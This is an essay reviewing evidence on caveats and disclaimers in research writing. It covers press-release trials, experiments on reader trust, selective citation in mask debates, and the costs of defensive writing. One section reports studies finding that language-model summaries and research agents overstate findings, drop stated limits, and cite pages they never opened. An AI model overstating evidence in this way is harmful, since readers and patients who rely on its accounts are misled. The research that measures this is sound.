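In a tweet quoted in BioEdge's *Is politics invading a leading science journal?*, Stavroula Kousta, the journal's chief editor, disagreed with people who thought that editors should judge such research only on its soundness and merit. She argued that researchers already have to weigh benefits and harms to the people they study, and that the same principles should apply to everyone their work affects. Horizons reports that the editors also said they did not mean to impede research on humans. In The College Fix's *Publication emphasizes guidelines are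 not mandatory*, the journal told its critics that authors did not have to follow the guidelines and that it was not removing published articles.

That answer is hard to reconcile with the text, in which the publisher says "we require" respectful content and keeps the right to retract. The critics often passed over the publisher's statements that researchers should be free from censorship and that the study of human differences is fundamental to health and equality. We would learn more from a count of the papers that editors changed or refused under these rules, with their reasons, than from either side's interpretation of the wording.

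The requirement could also make caveats less informative. When Benjamin and colleagues say that nobody can use their score to compare ethnic groups, readers can assume that they believe it, because nobody made them write it. Once editors can demand such statements, a suspicious reader may dismiss a sincere one as written only to get the paper published.

Kousta seems to have softened her position since. At a conference on science and ideology at the University of Southern California in January 2025, she walked the statement back "a bit", according to Why Evolution Is True's *Nature Human Behavior is back, this time touting “allyship”* (2025). Jerry Coyne, the biologist who writes the blog, is a critic of the policy, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate her retreat.

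### Restricting the data

Geneticists can also try to prevent misuse by controlling who uses their results. The consortium publishes the combined results of its studies, without information about any individual, so that other researchers can calculate scores for their own participants. In 2022 it was preparing terms of use for people who download the results.

Under these terms, researchers would have to confirm that they had read the American Society of Human Genetics' statement against linking genetics to racial supremacy. They would also have to acknowledge that comparisons of genetic predictions across ancestral groups are "usually scientifically confounded", meaning that other differences between the groups distort them. Researchers would see this disclaimer just before doing the analysis, and reading it would take about a minute. Someone determined to use the data for racist purposes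 could still agree to the terms, but couldn't later claim to be unaware of the warning.

A stricter policy would refuse access to anyone who wanted to study a sensitive question. In *How (not) to approach controversial genetics research*, the blogger wyclif (2022) attributes this policy to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and criticises it. He argues that if the agency won't allow research on a subject, "very radicalized people" will do it badly and take over the field. He adds that if nobody does it, ordinary people will notice the ban and assume that scientists are hiding something terrible.

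He supports this only with personal experience, and a ban on access would also hinder the radicals if they needed the same data. But his point about suspicion applies to the consortium's work. The people who assembled citations for message boards were using papers already published, which closing a database would not remove. Closing it would let them make a new claim, that scientists had withheld the evidence, and fewer researchers would be able to check it.

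Restrictions would also raise costs for researchers who have no interest in comparing groups. Benjamin and colleagues describe a trial in which half the children get free preschool. Knowing the children's polygenic scores helps separate the effect of preschool from other differences between them, and in this example it reduces the number of children needed by 13%. A trial that would have needed 1,000 children could then use 870, with about 65 fewer preschool places. At roughly $19,000 per place for the two-year programme they cite, that would save more than $1.2 million. Testing the DNA of the 870 children would cost about $26,000.

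## What experiments show about caveats and disclaimers

The geneticists' consortium could point to careful news articles about its work, but it could not show that its explanations were the reason for that care. Researchers who study health news have come closer to showing what makes coverage careful, because they can compare a scientific paper with its press release and the resulting news stories. Other researchers have shown caveats to readers, or checked what language models leave out when they summarise papers.

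### From press release to news story

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the original paper.

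| Exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it when the press release did | News stories containing it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than the paper gave | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Results from animals or cells applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggerations of their own, but they mostly repeated what universities had sent them. For causal claims, the researchers report an odds ratio of about 20. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 81% becomes 4.3 and 18% becomes 0.22, and 4.3 is about 20 times 0.22. Exaggerated stories were only four and a half times as common when the press release exaggerated, so odds ratios in this field can make an effect sound larger than the percentages do.

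Exaggeration didn't clearly help universities get into the news. Journalists covered 57% of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of the others. That gap could easily be chance, although the data can't rule out a real advantage of about 20 points. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) later combined these press releases with others from journals, 996 in all. The odds that a news story contained a caveat were nearly ten times higher when the press release had one, and caveats did not reduce coverage.

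These are correlations, and perhaps careful press officers just work on the studies that careful journalists cover. To test this, Adams, Challenger and colleagues ran a randomised trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019). Nine British press offices sent them drafts before release, and 312 press releases qualified. The researchers chose at random which edits to suggest for each draft. For some, they matched the headline and main claim to the evidence, so that a release about a correlational study would read "drinking wine may increase cancer risk", while one about an experiment could say "increases". For others, they added a disclaimer about what the design could show, for example that an observational study "does not allow us to conclude that drinking wine caused the increased cancer risk". Some drafts got both edits, and the control group got only an irrelevant synonym.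 Press offices could refuse any suggestion.

Two coders then read 2,257 news stories without knowing which edits the researchers had suggested.

| What the news story contained | Researchers intended to edit the press release | They did not | The press release had the wording when issued | It did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
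| A statement about cause and effect | 15% | 10% | 20% | Under 1% |

The first two columns of figures compare the groups as they were randomly assigned, and there only the difference in headlines is statistically significant. The last two compare results by the wording journalists actually saw. Those differences are much larger, but press offices partly chose the wording, so this comparison is no longer randomized.

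The trial was weak because the groups ended up too similar. Many press officers were already writing cautiously, and they turned down about two in five of the suggested statements. The researchers estimated that 40% of the press releases in the groups meant to have a statement contained one, compared with 17% of the rest. If one news story in five repeats such a statement, that 23-point gap between press releases should produce a gap of about five points in the news, which is what the trial found. This result is consistent with a real effect, but in a trial of this size it could also be due to chance.

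Kwa expected METR's caveats to get lost in the hype, and about four in five of these news stories did leave the disclaimer out. Cautious wording in the claim itself survived better. Among observational studies, 64% of stories made a cautious main claim when the press release did, but 34% did so even when it did not. Rewording therefore raised the share by 30 percentage points, compared with 19 for adding a disclaimer. This favours rewording, though by less than the raw percentages suggest.

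Adams and colleagues counted a statement wherever it appeared in a story, though some readers may not have reached it. In *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations*, press officers told interviewers that it was important to include a caveat, but that its position did not necessarily matter. Journalists have repeatedly said that the public is unlikely to read a whole article.

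Poynter, a journalism institute, describes a computer analysis of hundreds of thousands of articles and papers which found that journalists often understated results, perhaps because they thought it safer. Some seem to replace exact numbers with words like "roughly". Fiscutean and Rosu counted words that express scientific uncertainty and found more of them in both general and specialist media early in the COVID-19 pandemic. By the time the pandemic was declared over, the general outlets had returned to their previous level, but the specialist ones had not.

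### What readers make of a caveat

Caveats do not seem to make news reports less interesting. In three experiments, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, gave people news reports with and without sentences such as "Further research is needed to validate the results". Readers found the reports with caveats more cautious, but just as interesting and easy to understand. However, the quoted caveat would fit almost any study, and it doesn't specify which conclusion readers should avoid.

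Authors also worry that admitting uncertainty will make people distrust them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read about unemployment in Britain, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Some also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the combined effects from all four experiments, in standard deviations, compared with giving the figure alone.

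| | Range in numbers | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and one of 0.5 moderate, so the range barely reduced trust in the source, while the vaguer statement reduced it more. The researchers repeated the comparison on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but trusted it about as much. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) later surveyed 10,519 people for *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, and likewise found that a range around COVID-19 statistics might slightly lower trust in the number but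 didn't affect trust in its source.

The word "estimated" had no detectable effect on how uncertain people thought the number was, which supports Pinker's complaint about hedges. People also differ considerably in what they take "likely" or "unlikely" to mean, according to earlier research summarised by van der Bles and colleagues. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses such words for defined ranges of probability, and a reader who hasn't seen the definitions may infer a different probability.

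Numerical ranges have problems too. When the researchers halved or doubled the range, it did not clearly affect how uncertain people thought the figure was. That is discouraging for METR, whose intervals matter mainly because they are so wide. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that across several studies of environmental risks, between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups on breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused less-educated women and lowered their trust in the information.

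SciCommBites' *Hitting the brakes on the hype train* describes an experiment in which caveats made a news report more credible only when they came from scientists who had worked on the study. An author may therefore gain some credibility by stating the caveats herself instead of leaving them to outside critics.

Most of these experiments measured interest or trust, but for defensive writing it is more useful to know whether a disclaimer stops people from drawing the wrong conclusion. Someone can trust the algebra team completely and still conclude that computer tutoring doesn't work. There are reasons to expect such conclusions to be hard to prevent. *Causal theory error in college students’ understanding of science studies* argues that people tend to see a cause behind any two things that occur together, and that recognising this tendency may matter more than extensive training in research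 methods.

### What language models leave out

Many people now get summaries of research from a chatbot instead of a journalist. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 chatbot summaries with the original texts from leading science and medical journals. The summaries came from four older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2) and six that were current in March 2025 (ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek).

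A summary counted as too broad if, unlike the original, it dropped a quantity and described a whole category (as in "parental warmth is protective"), put a past-tense result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. The table shows how often the newer models' summaries of 100 medical abstracts were too broad.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that told the model to avoid inaccuracies |
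|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. They also had three of the models summarise 100 full medical articles that specialists had already summarised for a medical newsletter. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the specialists'.

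Some of the changes are fairly harmless. One abstract said that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind, and a model changed this to "does not significantly increase". Others could affect patients. In a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, young people who took one of two weekly doses for 26 weeks had a greater improvement in blood sugar than those given a placebo. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", leaving out the doses and the 26 weeks, even though both were in the same sentence as the finding. A model that treated the algebra trial this way would turn "after one term, this program" into a statement about computer tutoring. Writing a limit into a claim therefore protects it less well from a language model than from someone who copies the sentence.

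Peters and Chin-Yee say that newer models tended to do worse, but this depends heavily on which models they compare. Once the abstracts that were already broad are subtracted, GPT-4 Turbo added broad conclusions to 30% of the medical abstracts when given the simple request. Among newer models, DeepSeek added them to 26%, ChatGPT-4.5 to 21% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20%.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested newer systems on a harder task, writing reports from many sources. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge then scored how far the conclusion overstated the evidence on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant materially misleading. On the largest of four sets of questions, the share of conclusions that scored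 3 or more was 27% for GPT Sol 5.6, 29% for GPT Luna 5.6, just over half for Claude Opus 5.5, about 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

The task was too different for these rates to show whether models have improved since 2025, but they do show that current systems still leave out limits stated in their sources, partly because they don't always read those sources. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. A system that reads only the abstract will miss a caveat in the discussion section. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a language model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study covered only one model and a few journals, but authors can easily follow its advice to make the abstract as cautious as the paper.

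### How opponents of masks quoted research

Unlike these studies, *Selective and deceptive citation in the construction of dueling consensuses* (Beers, Nguyễn and colleagues, 2023) looked for people who wanted to get a paper wrong. It examined arguments about face masks during the first year of the pandemic. The researchers collected 5.1 million Twitter posts from threads of replies to American governors and picked out the most widely shared links about whether masks work. These links led to 81 articles, videos and other items, 40 of them critical of masks. The researchers then recorded all 1,496 citations in these items by hand.

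Opponents of masks cited much of the same research as everyone else, often with formatted reference lists and terms like "statistical significance". But they used 9% of the citations on their sites to tell readers to disregard a study, compared with 4% on the other sites and 1.3% in scientific papers about masks.

The most-cited paper, by Leung and colleagues, reported in its abstract that surgical masks could prevent people with symptoms from spreading coronaviruses and influenza. Supporters of masks usually quoted or paraphrased that finding. Opponents presented a limit on the finding as the main result, quoting a sentence from the discussion section that said the masks reduced influenza virus in droplets "but not in aerosols". Any honest account of the study had to include that limit, so the researchers could not have protected themselves by omitting it. Supporters who repeated only the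 abstract were also selective, but they at least chose the paper's main finding.

Another paper, by Long and colleagues, compared surgical masks with the tighter-fitting N95 respirators and found "no statistically significant differences" in how well they prevented several infections. Three websites quoted this sentence without its context, which made it look as if neither kind worked. Long and colleagues could have made the sentence harder to misuse by including the comparison in it, as in "N95 respirators prevented no more infections than surgical masks did".

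Later corrections did not stop the misuse. In a 2015 paper, MacIntyre and colleagues cautioned against cloth masks in hospitals. Over two years of the pandemic, MacIntyre published at least ten papers supporting masks, including a follow-up offering a possible explanation for the earlier result. Opponents of masks kept citing the 2015 paper, which came up on one of the most popular television programmes in the United States and in a successful legal challenge to mask mandates on public transport.

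Beers and colleagues recommend writing abstracts that are harder to misquote and putting large warning boxes on papers that people have misused or are likely to misuse. Both seem sensible, but the researchers only observed what people did with existing papers, so they cannot say whether either would have worked. They ask others to test both. Their sample also came from political arguments on Twitter, which probably attracted unusually committed people.

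Researchers who are not conspiracy theorists can also cite selectively. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, a study of reviews about diet and heart disease, concluded that researchers seemed to disagree because they cited different evidence, not because they interpreted the same evidence differently. Earlier work on dietary salt had found two almost separate bodies of literature, one for each side of the debate.

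### Why cooperative readers are a poor guide

Researchers have tested fairly thoroughly whether caveats affect good-faith readers' interest and trust. They have tested journalists in one randomised trial, which was too weak to settle much, and language models in several large comparisons. They have also observed bad-faith readers, but none of the studies here randomly varied a disclaimer to see how such readers would respond.

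The results for good-faith readers don't apply to the textbook publisher. In the trust experiments, the researchers chose the text, and participants had no reason to want a particular answer and weren't asked to persuade anyone else. The publisher picks his own paper and wants to persuade people, so a disclaimer that works on every participant in an experiment could have no effect on what he publishes.

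Van der Bles and colleagues came closest to testing motivated readers when they used migration figures. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but both sides reacted to the stated uncertainty in about the same way. However, the participants were answering questions about a text, and having a strong opinion doesn't necessarily make someone willing to misquote it.

### An experiment on hostile quotation

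Researchers could recruit people online and pay them to play the textbook publisher. Each would write a short post against computer tutoring, quoting at least one of six invented research papers, none of which showed that tutoring programs fail in general. Writers could make that general claim or a narrower one that the papers supported. They would earn a bonus if their post turned other people against tutoring programs, which would give them a reason to overstate the evidence.

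One of the six papers would be the algebra trial. The researchers would assign each writer at random to one of four groups:

| Group | The algebra trial | The other five papers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | States that pupils who used the program scored no higher | No disclaimers |
| Disclaimer | Adds that this does not show computer tutoring is ineffective in general | No disclaimers |
| Reworded | States that after one term, this program had changed scores by less than three points | No disclaimers |
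| All guarded | Adds the disclaimer | A similar disclaimer in each |

The researchers would count how many posts misused the algebra trial and how many misused any of the six papers. If the disclaimer reduced misuse of the trial but not the total, writers would have misused another paper instead. The last group would show whether that changes when every author writes defensively. With about 350 writers in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in misuse from 40% with the plain version to 30% with the disclaimer.

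To test whether a disclaimer also helps after the misuse has happened, the researchers would show the posts to a separate group of readers, some of whom would also see a reply. The reply would quote the paper's disclaimer if it had one, and otherwise make the same point in the replier's own words. The researchers would then ask all the readers whether computer tutoring works. If the quoted disclaimer changed more minds than the replier's own words, it would be worth including even if every hostile writer had ignored it. Afterwards, the researchers would tell all the participants that the papers were invented.

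Paid writers would have less patience and money than a company or a political movement, so a result in favour of disclaimers would need checking on real papers. Researchers could get permission from preprint authors on contested subjects to add a disclaimer to a random half of the preprints, then search for misuse over the following year, as Beers and colleagues did for masks. Misuse of any one paper is probably rare, which would make an effect much harder to detect. If people misused 10% of the unguarded preprints and disclaimers halved that rate, the researchers would need about 430 preprints in each half to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

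## Counting the costs to writers, readers and research

An experiment like this could show how much misuse a disclaimer prevents, but an author would still need to know its drawbacks. There are at least six, and researchers have measured few of them directly.

| Cost | Who bears it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and review time | Authors, co-authors and reviewers | A small survey about a similar compulsory statement |
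| Reading time | Everyone who reads the text | Many measurements of reading speed |
| A main point that is harder to find | Readers | Experiments on a related effect in drug advertisements |
| Delay | People who would have used the finding sooner | Apparently no measurements |
| Claims weakened until they are false | People who rely on them | Documented cases, but no estimate of how common they are |
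| Work never published | Authors and everyone who would have used it | Writers' own accounts |

### Time to write and time to read

The best evidence on drafting time comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2020 its organisers required every submission to include a statement of the work's possible good and bad effects on society. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper. The vast majority of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the statement, and almost half did not find it challenging.

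Such statements address the effects of a technique more than the misuse of a sentence, so they are only a rough guide to disclaimers. Two hours is very little compared with the months that go into a paper. But the conference received over 9,000 submissions. Assuming each statement took one hour, the requirement took about 9,000 hours, or about five years of one person's full-time work.

Reading time is easier to estimate. Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. At 240 words a minute, the 44-word disclaimer that Turner, posting as TurnTrout, added to his essay takes 11 seconds to read. Assuming 10,000 readers, that is about 31 hours in total. Kokotajlo's proposed 96-word text would have taken them about 67 hours.

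The 31 hours could be anywhere from 24 to 42 at the speeds most adults read. Difficult prose may take longer. In two older tests that Brysbaert describes, students read college-level passages at only 130 to 212 words a minute, though they also had to spot a word that didn't belong in each passage.

### A main point that is harder to find

Additional caveats might also make the important ones seem less important. The most relevant experiments concern American drug advertisements, which have to list minor side effects along with serious ones. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) describes an experiment in which 804 people listened to a real commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard the full 78-second commercial, and the others heard a version three seconds shorter that left out three of the minor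 side effects. People who heard the full list rated the side effects as less severe, although they remembered more of the major ones.

The researchers think that people average the items on such a list instead of adding them up. For example, if a listener rated a stroke 9 out of 10 for seriousness and a dry mouth 1, a drug that can cause only a stroke would get a 9. A drug that can cause both would get a 5, although it is worse.

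Sivanathan and Kakkar combined their comparisons, which involved 2,855 people, and found that listing minor side effects lowered the severity ratings by 0.285 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.203 to 0.366). This fairly small effect disappeared when they printed the major side effects in larger, bold red type.

If readers average caveats in the same way, the algebra team would weaken its most important caveat, that the trial covered one program for one term, by listing it beside the pupils' ages and the date of the test. But nobody in these experiments read a research paper or had to find its main point. The experiments are better evidence that minor caveats weaken serious ones than that caveats hide a finding.

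In a comment on the effective altruism essay against defensive writing, someone who edits other people's work says that good prose often lets readers see how a thought got from the writer's mind to the page. The commenter thinks this is very hard for someone preoccupied with never writing anything others could criticise.

### Delay, weakened claims and unpublished work

A disclaimer may take ten minutes to draft, but if the algebra team disagrees about the wording, it may hold the paper back for two weeks. Schools choosing software during that time won't have the result. The delay matters more when a finding goes out of date quickly. A result about algebra lessons can probably wait, but an AI company may within months replace the model that a paper describes.

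Bowman accused some language researchers of weakening claims until they were false. This can do far more harm than taking a few extra seconds of each reader's time, because people then act on a mistake. Authors rarely say why they chose a weak wording, so it is hard to tell how many of these errors come from defensiveness.

Work that nobody publishes is harder still to count. One LessWrong commenter says that defensive writing diverts energy from the subject to fighting imaginary future critics. When this becomes overwhelming, the commenter deletes the post or leaves it in drafts, and now has "a large graveyard of dead posts". On the effective altruism forum, an anonymous member of more than seven years reposted Sabien's *Killing Socrates*, a complaint about critical commenters, and said they had more or less stopped posting for the same reasons.

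Another participant in the LessWrong discussion estimates abandoning about two comments for every one submitted, most often from loss of interest and next most often because of the work of preventing misinterpretations. This person guesses that 5 to 10% of the abandoned comments would have done more harm than good, so not every abandoned comment is a loss. These accounts come from a few people who chose to write about the problem, and others may draft just as defensively but still publish.

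### Protecting the author or preventing misuse

These three people worried about their critics. Most complaints about defensive writing also concern the author's reputation rather than misuse of the author's claims.

The effective altruism essay takes some of its examples from its own text. Its author wrote "I claim this is" where "this is" would have told readers just as much, and admits that the extra words benefit only the writer and burden readers. The essay also criticises authors who describe all their background reading to prove that they did the work. Readers don't need to know whether an author read one book or fifty to find one interesting thing to teach.

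Academic papers have similar padding. In Scientific American's *Defensive Scholarly Writing and Science Communication*, the anthropologist Kate Clancy recalls checking the proofs of a paper and being horrified at how stiff and lifeless it was. She then recognised that she had written some of it to appease a reviewer, some to avoid insulting colleagues, and one paragraph to make sure she had cited everybody. She had also severely limited her conclusions because researchers who overstate their findings "will get blasted".

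Clancy also anticipates hostile responses to her blog posts, but there it mostly makes her write more clearly. She suggests she may be less afraid there because she needs her university job more than the blog. Expecting criticism can therefore improve an author's prose, if the likely critics would complain that they couldn't follow it.

Both kinds of defence take up readers' time, but they benefit different people. Suppose the algebra team writes, "We have long supported the use of technology in schools." This protects the team from seeming hostile to software but does nothing for a school that the textbook publisher has misled. "This trial does not show that computer tutoring is ineffective in general" might help the school, but the team gains little from it. Authors are therefore likely to write too many sentences of the first kind, which benefit them and mostly use up their readers' time,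 and too few of the second. Some sentences do both, as Turner's disclaimer could protect AI pessimists from blame and also protected Turner from seeming to blame them.

### Whether writers or readers should change

The effective altruism essay asks readers to begin by assuming that an author means well and has something coherent to say. It argues that disclaimers otherwise perpetuate themselves, because an author who leaves out the usual one looks guilty of holding the view it rejects, even if nobody in the community holds that view.

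The commenter who complained of an "arms race of humble writing" doubts that anyone can end it alone, and cares too much about being heard to risk writing plainly. The essayist agrees, and still adds modest phrases when the message seems important enough. People in the thread suggest changing the forum's guidelines to say that confidence is fine, or writing more low-stakes comments in a natural tone to lower the average modesty. The commenter thinks writing plainly is harder for women because they have more training in modesty and expect to be disliked without it.

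They also disagree about who bears the burden. The essay says readers do, because they have to get through the extra words. The commenter replies that if the average forum member takes in an argument better when its author sounds modest, the modesty helps readers and burdens the writer. This may well be true while readers reward modesty, but it doesn't show that readers would be worse off if everyone stopped expecting it.

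Another commenter defends some of these phrases because readers can learn from a short statement at the top whether a bold claim comes from a specialist after long research or from a newcomer with a hunch. The essay's author accepts that "in my opinion" sometimes helps readers decide how much to rely on a claim.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion objects to blaming authors for defensive writing. Authors write this way because they justifiably fear attack, the participant argues, and anyone who wants them to stop should calm the comments down. The participant concedes that caveats do little to prevent bad comments, but says they make it more likely that another reader will understand the point and correct a bad comment without the author's help.

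This resembles the teacher who finds the algebra team's disclaimer and posts it in reply to the textbook publisher. The correction probably works better on a forum, where it appears directly below the mistake and most people who see one will see the other. On a company's website, the teacher has nowhere to reply.

### One author's effort and many readers' time

A footnote in Turner's essay on authors' responsibility gives Guive Assadi's argument for placing much of the burden on authors. If one author works hard to write clearly, she saves many readers the time it would take to interpret her. With 10,000 readers, an hour of extra work is offset if it saves each of them just over a third of a second.

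But the same multiplication counts against long disclaimers, since each second of reading that an author adds takes those readers nearly three hours in total. Assadi's argument therefore supports writing clear sentences more than adding extra ones. An author who spent an hour cutting a disclaimer from 96 words to 44 would save the readers 36 hours, provided the shorter version worked as well. Turner's version did leave out some of what Kokotajlo had wanted.

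### A break-even rule

A simple rule compares these costs with the benefit. A defence pays for itself if

p × s × H > A + N × r

Here p is the chance that somebody misuses the claim if the authors do nothing, s is the share of misuse that the defence prevents, and H is the harm misuse would do. On the other side, A is the time the authors spend, N is the number of readers and r is the time each reader spends. H, A and r must be in the same unit, and hours of people's time are convenient because most of the known burdens are already measured in hours.

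For Turner's disclaimer and Kokotajlo's longer text, the values could be:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 44 or 96 words | Word count |
| Reading speed | 240 words a minute | Rounded from Brysbaert's average |
| Number of readers | 10,000 | Assumed |
| Author's time | 1 hour | Assumed |
| Chance of misuse | 20% | Assumed |
| Harm if misuse happens | 5,000 hours | Assumed |
| Share of misuse prevented | 0 to 20% | Assumed |

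The expected harm without a disclaimer is 20% of 5,000 hours, or 1,000 hours. The total time lost is about 32 hours for the shorter text and 68 for the longer one.

| Share of misuse prevented | Hours saved | Net result, 44 words | Net result, 96 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −32 | −68 |
| 1% | 10 | −22 | −58 |
| 5% | 50 | +18 | −18 |
| 10% | 100 | +68 | +32 |
| 20% | 200 | +168 | +132 |

Turner's disclaimer breaks even if it prevents 3.2% of the misuse, and Kokotajlo's text breaks even if it prevents 6.8%. The longer text is better only if its extra 52 words prevent at least another 3.6% of the misuse.

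The result depends much more on the assumed values than on the measured reading speed. A speed of 175 words a minute would raise the break-even point for the shorter disclaimer only from 3.2% to 4.3%. But if misuse did 500 hours of harm instead of 5,000, the disclaimer would have to prevent 32% of it to break even, which is well outside the range in the table. Turner and Kokotajlo could have agreed about every cost and still reached opposite conclusions, because they expected different numbers of misusers to take notice.

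The upper limit of 20% is loosely based on the trial of British press releases, in which about one in five news stories repeated the press release's disclaimer. That limit would be reasonable for journalists if a disclaimer helped only when they repeated it. The share could be zero for bad-faith readers, particularly since misuse that moves to another paper doesn't count as prevented.

Even then, the disclaimer might save more time than it takes by helping readers who would have misunderstood the text in good faith. If it spared one reader in a hundred a 20-minute mistake (both figures assumed), it would save readers 33 hours, slightly more than the total time it takes.

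### What the sum leaves out

Most of the people who spend 11 seconds reading a disclaimer are not the people misuse would harm. Without ever opening the paper, pupils may lose a program that would have helped them, and AI pessimists may be blamed for a model's behaviour. Adding up hours hides this difference. It also treats ten thousand people losing 11 seconds each, which they would hardly notice, as equivalent to one person losing 31 hours. Some harms, such as encouragement to racist violence, can't sensibly be measured in hours.

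The calculation also assumes that readers treat the five-hundredth disclaimer like the first. People who have seen nearly the same sentence in every paper may learn to skip it. They then save the 11 seconds, but the share of misuse prevented falls towards zero, and they may also skip the one disclaimer that contains a serious warning.

The NeurIPS survey suggests that authors can stop taking such statements seriously even sooner than readers do. In the first year of the requirement, one researcher expected the statements to become "pro forma", because people could look at previous years' papers for inspiration. Another remarked, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." More than three-quarters of the researchers who had submitted papers believed that the conference took no account of the statements. When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most, 92% of respondents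 wanted examples, which would save drafting time but also make copying easier. Still, some respondents found it valuable to think about the effects of their work.

A norm of putting disclaimers in every paper can fail the break-even test even when the disclaimers that matter would easily pass it. Suppose that all 9,000 papers at a conference carried a 44-word disclaimer, and that each disclaimer took an hour to write and had 100 readers. Writing and reading them would take about 11,750 hours in total. Suppose also that one paper in a thousand was misused, that each misuse did 5,000 hours of harm, and that the disclaimers prevented 5% of that harm. They would save 2,250 hours, less than a fifth of the time they took. All the savings would come from nine papers, whose disclaimers would take only about 12 hours to write and read. Every figure here is an assumption except the disclaimer's length,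 the reading speed and the approximate number of papers.

An author under such a norm would also avoid looking suspicious by adding the disclaimer, a benefit the rule leaves out. That gives her a reason to keep adding it even after everyone has stopped reading it.
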